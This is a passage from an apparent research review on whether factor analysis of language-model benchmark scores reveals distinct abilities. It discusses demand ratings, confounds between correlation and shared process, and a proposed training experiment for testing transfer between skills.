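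The ratings also give a reason to distrust factor names that come from benchmark labels. Zhou and colleagues expected that a good test of an ability would require a wide range of levels of that ability and low levels of all others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but the only demand that met their threshold was attention to details in the text. The only one that met it in three tests of reasoning about time was everyday knowledge. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, since a test whose questions all require the same high level of reasoning would fail too.

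The volume and unusualness of questions correlate strongly with their other demands, so it is hard to tell from existing benchmarks whether tasks share a factor because they require the same ability or because of how much material each question contains.

A statistical model that uses the ratings predicts a language model's success on questions from new benchmarks with an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The ratings therefore reflect real differences between the questions, but they don't show that models have 18 separate abilities, because questions that are hard in one respect tend to be hard in others.

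Zhou and colleagues are right that factors depend on the sample of models. But they overstate the instability of factor analysis when they say that Burnell and colleagues found different factors from Ilić and Gignac with the same method. One study was exploratory, the other began with a confirmatory model, and they used different tasks.

### From correlations to processes

Suppose ten developers each train a model on equal numbers of law and chemistry questions, from 1,000 of each for the smallest model to 10,000 for the largest. Suppose also that training in one subject doesn't improve performance in the other. Law and chemistry scores will still correlate almost perfectly across the ten models, and a factor analysis will put them on one factor. A model trained only on law, however, will do well in law and badly in chemistry.

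Tasks can also depend on the same process without sharing a factor. If all models read English equally well, reading ability doesn't vary and cannot form a factor, even though every task depends on it. Nor does a shared factor always mean a shared process. Sha and Zhao similarly warn that highly correlated results may come from one capability or from distinct capabilities that happen to vary together in current models.

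An experiment could separate these possibilities by training copies of one base model on a single skill and then testing them on the others. If GSM8K, BBQ and TruthfulQA share the HELM reasoning factor because they depend on one trainable ability, training on arithmetic word problems should also raise scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA. The experiment would also need control copies trained on material of the same length and format but without arithmetic, so that the researcher doesn't mistake better formatting for better reasoning.

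Existing training results suggest that one skill can help another less than a high correlation between them implies. CodeLlama's extra training on code improved its HumanEval scores but not its MMLU or HellaSwag scores, although all three benchmarks contribute to the same general component across models. Jin and colleagues' training on IFEval prompts likewise did little or nothing for MATH scores.

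A lack of improvement on other tasks is not conclusive, because a model may forget other skills during narrow training, though mixing in general text would reduce this problem. Improvement would also be ambiguous, since arithmetic practice might teach a model to check its answers, which could help with BBQ even if the two tasks otherwise have little in common. A shared process would be considerably more likely if removing the weights that changed most during arithmetic practice lowered BBQ scores much more than removing the same number of random weights, and left performance on unrelated tasks mostly intact.
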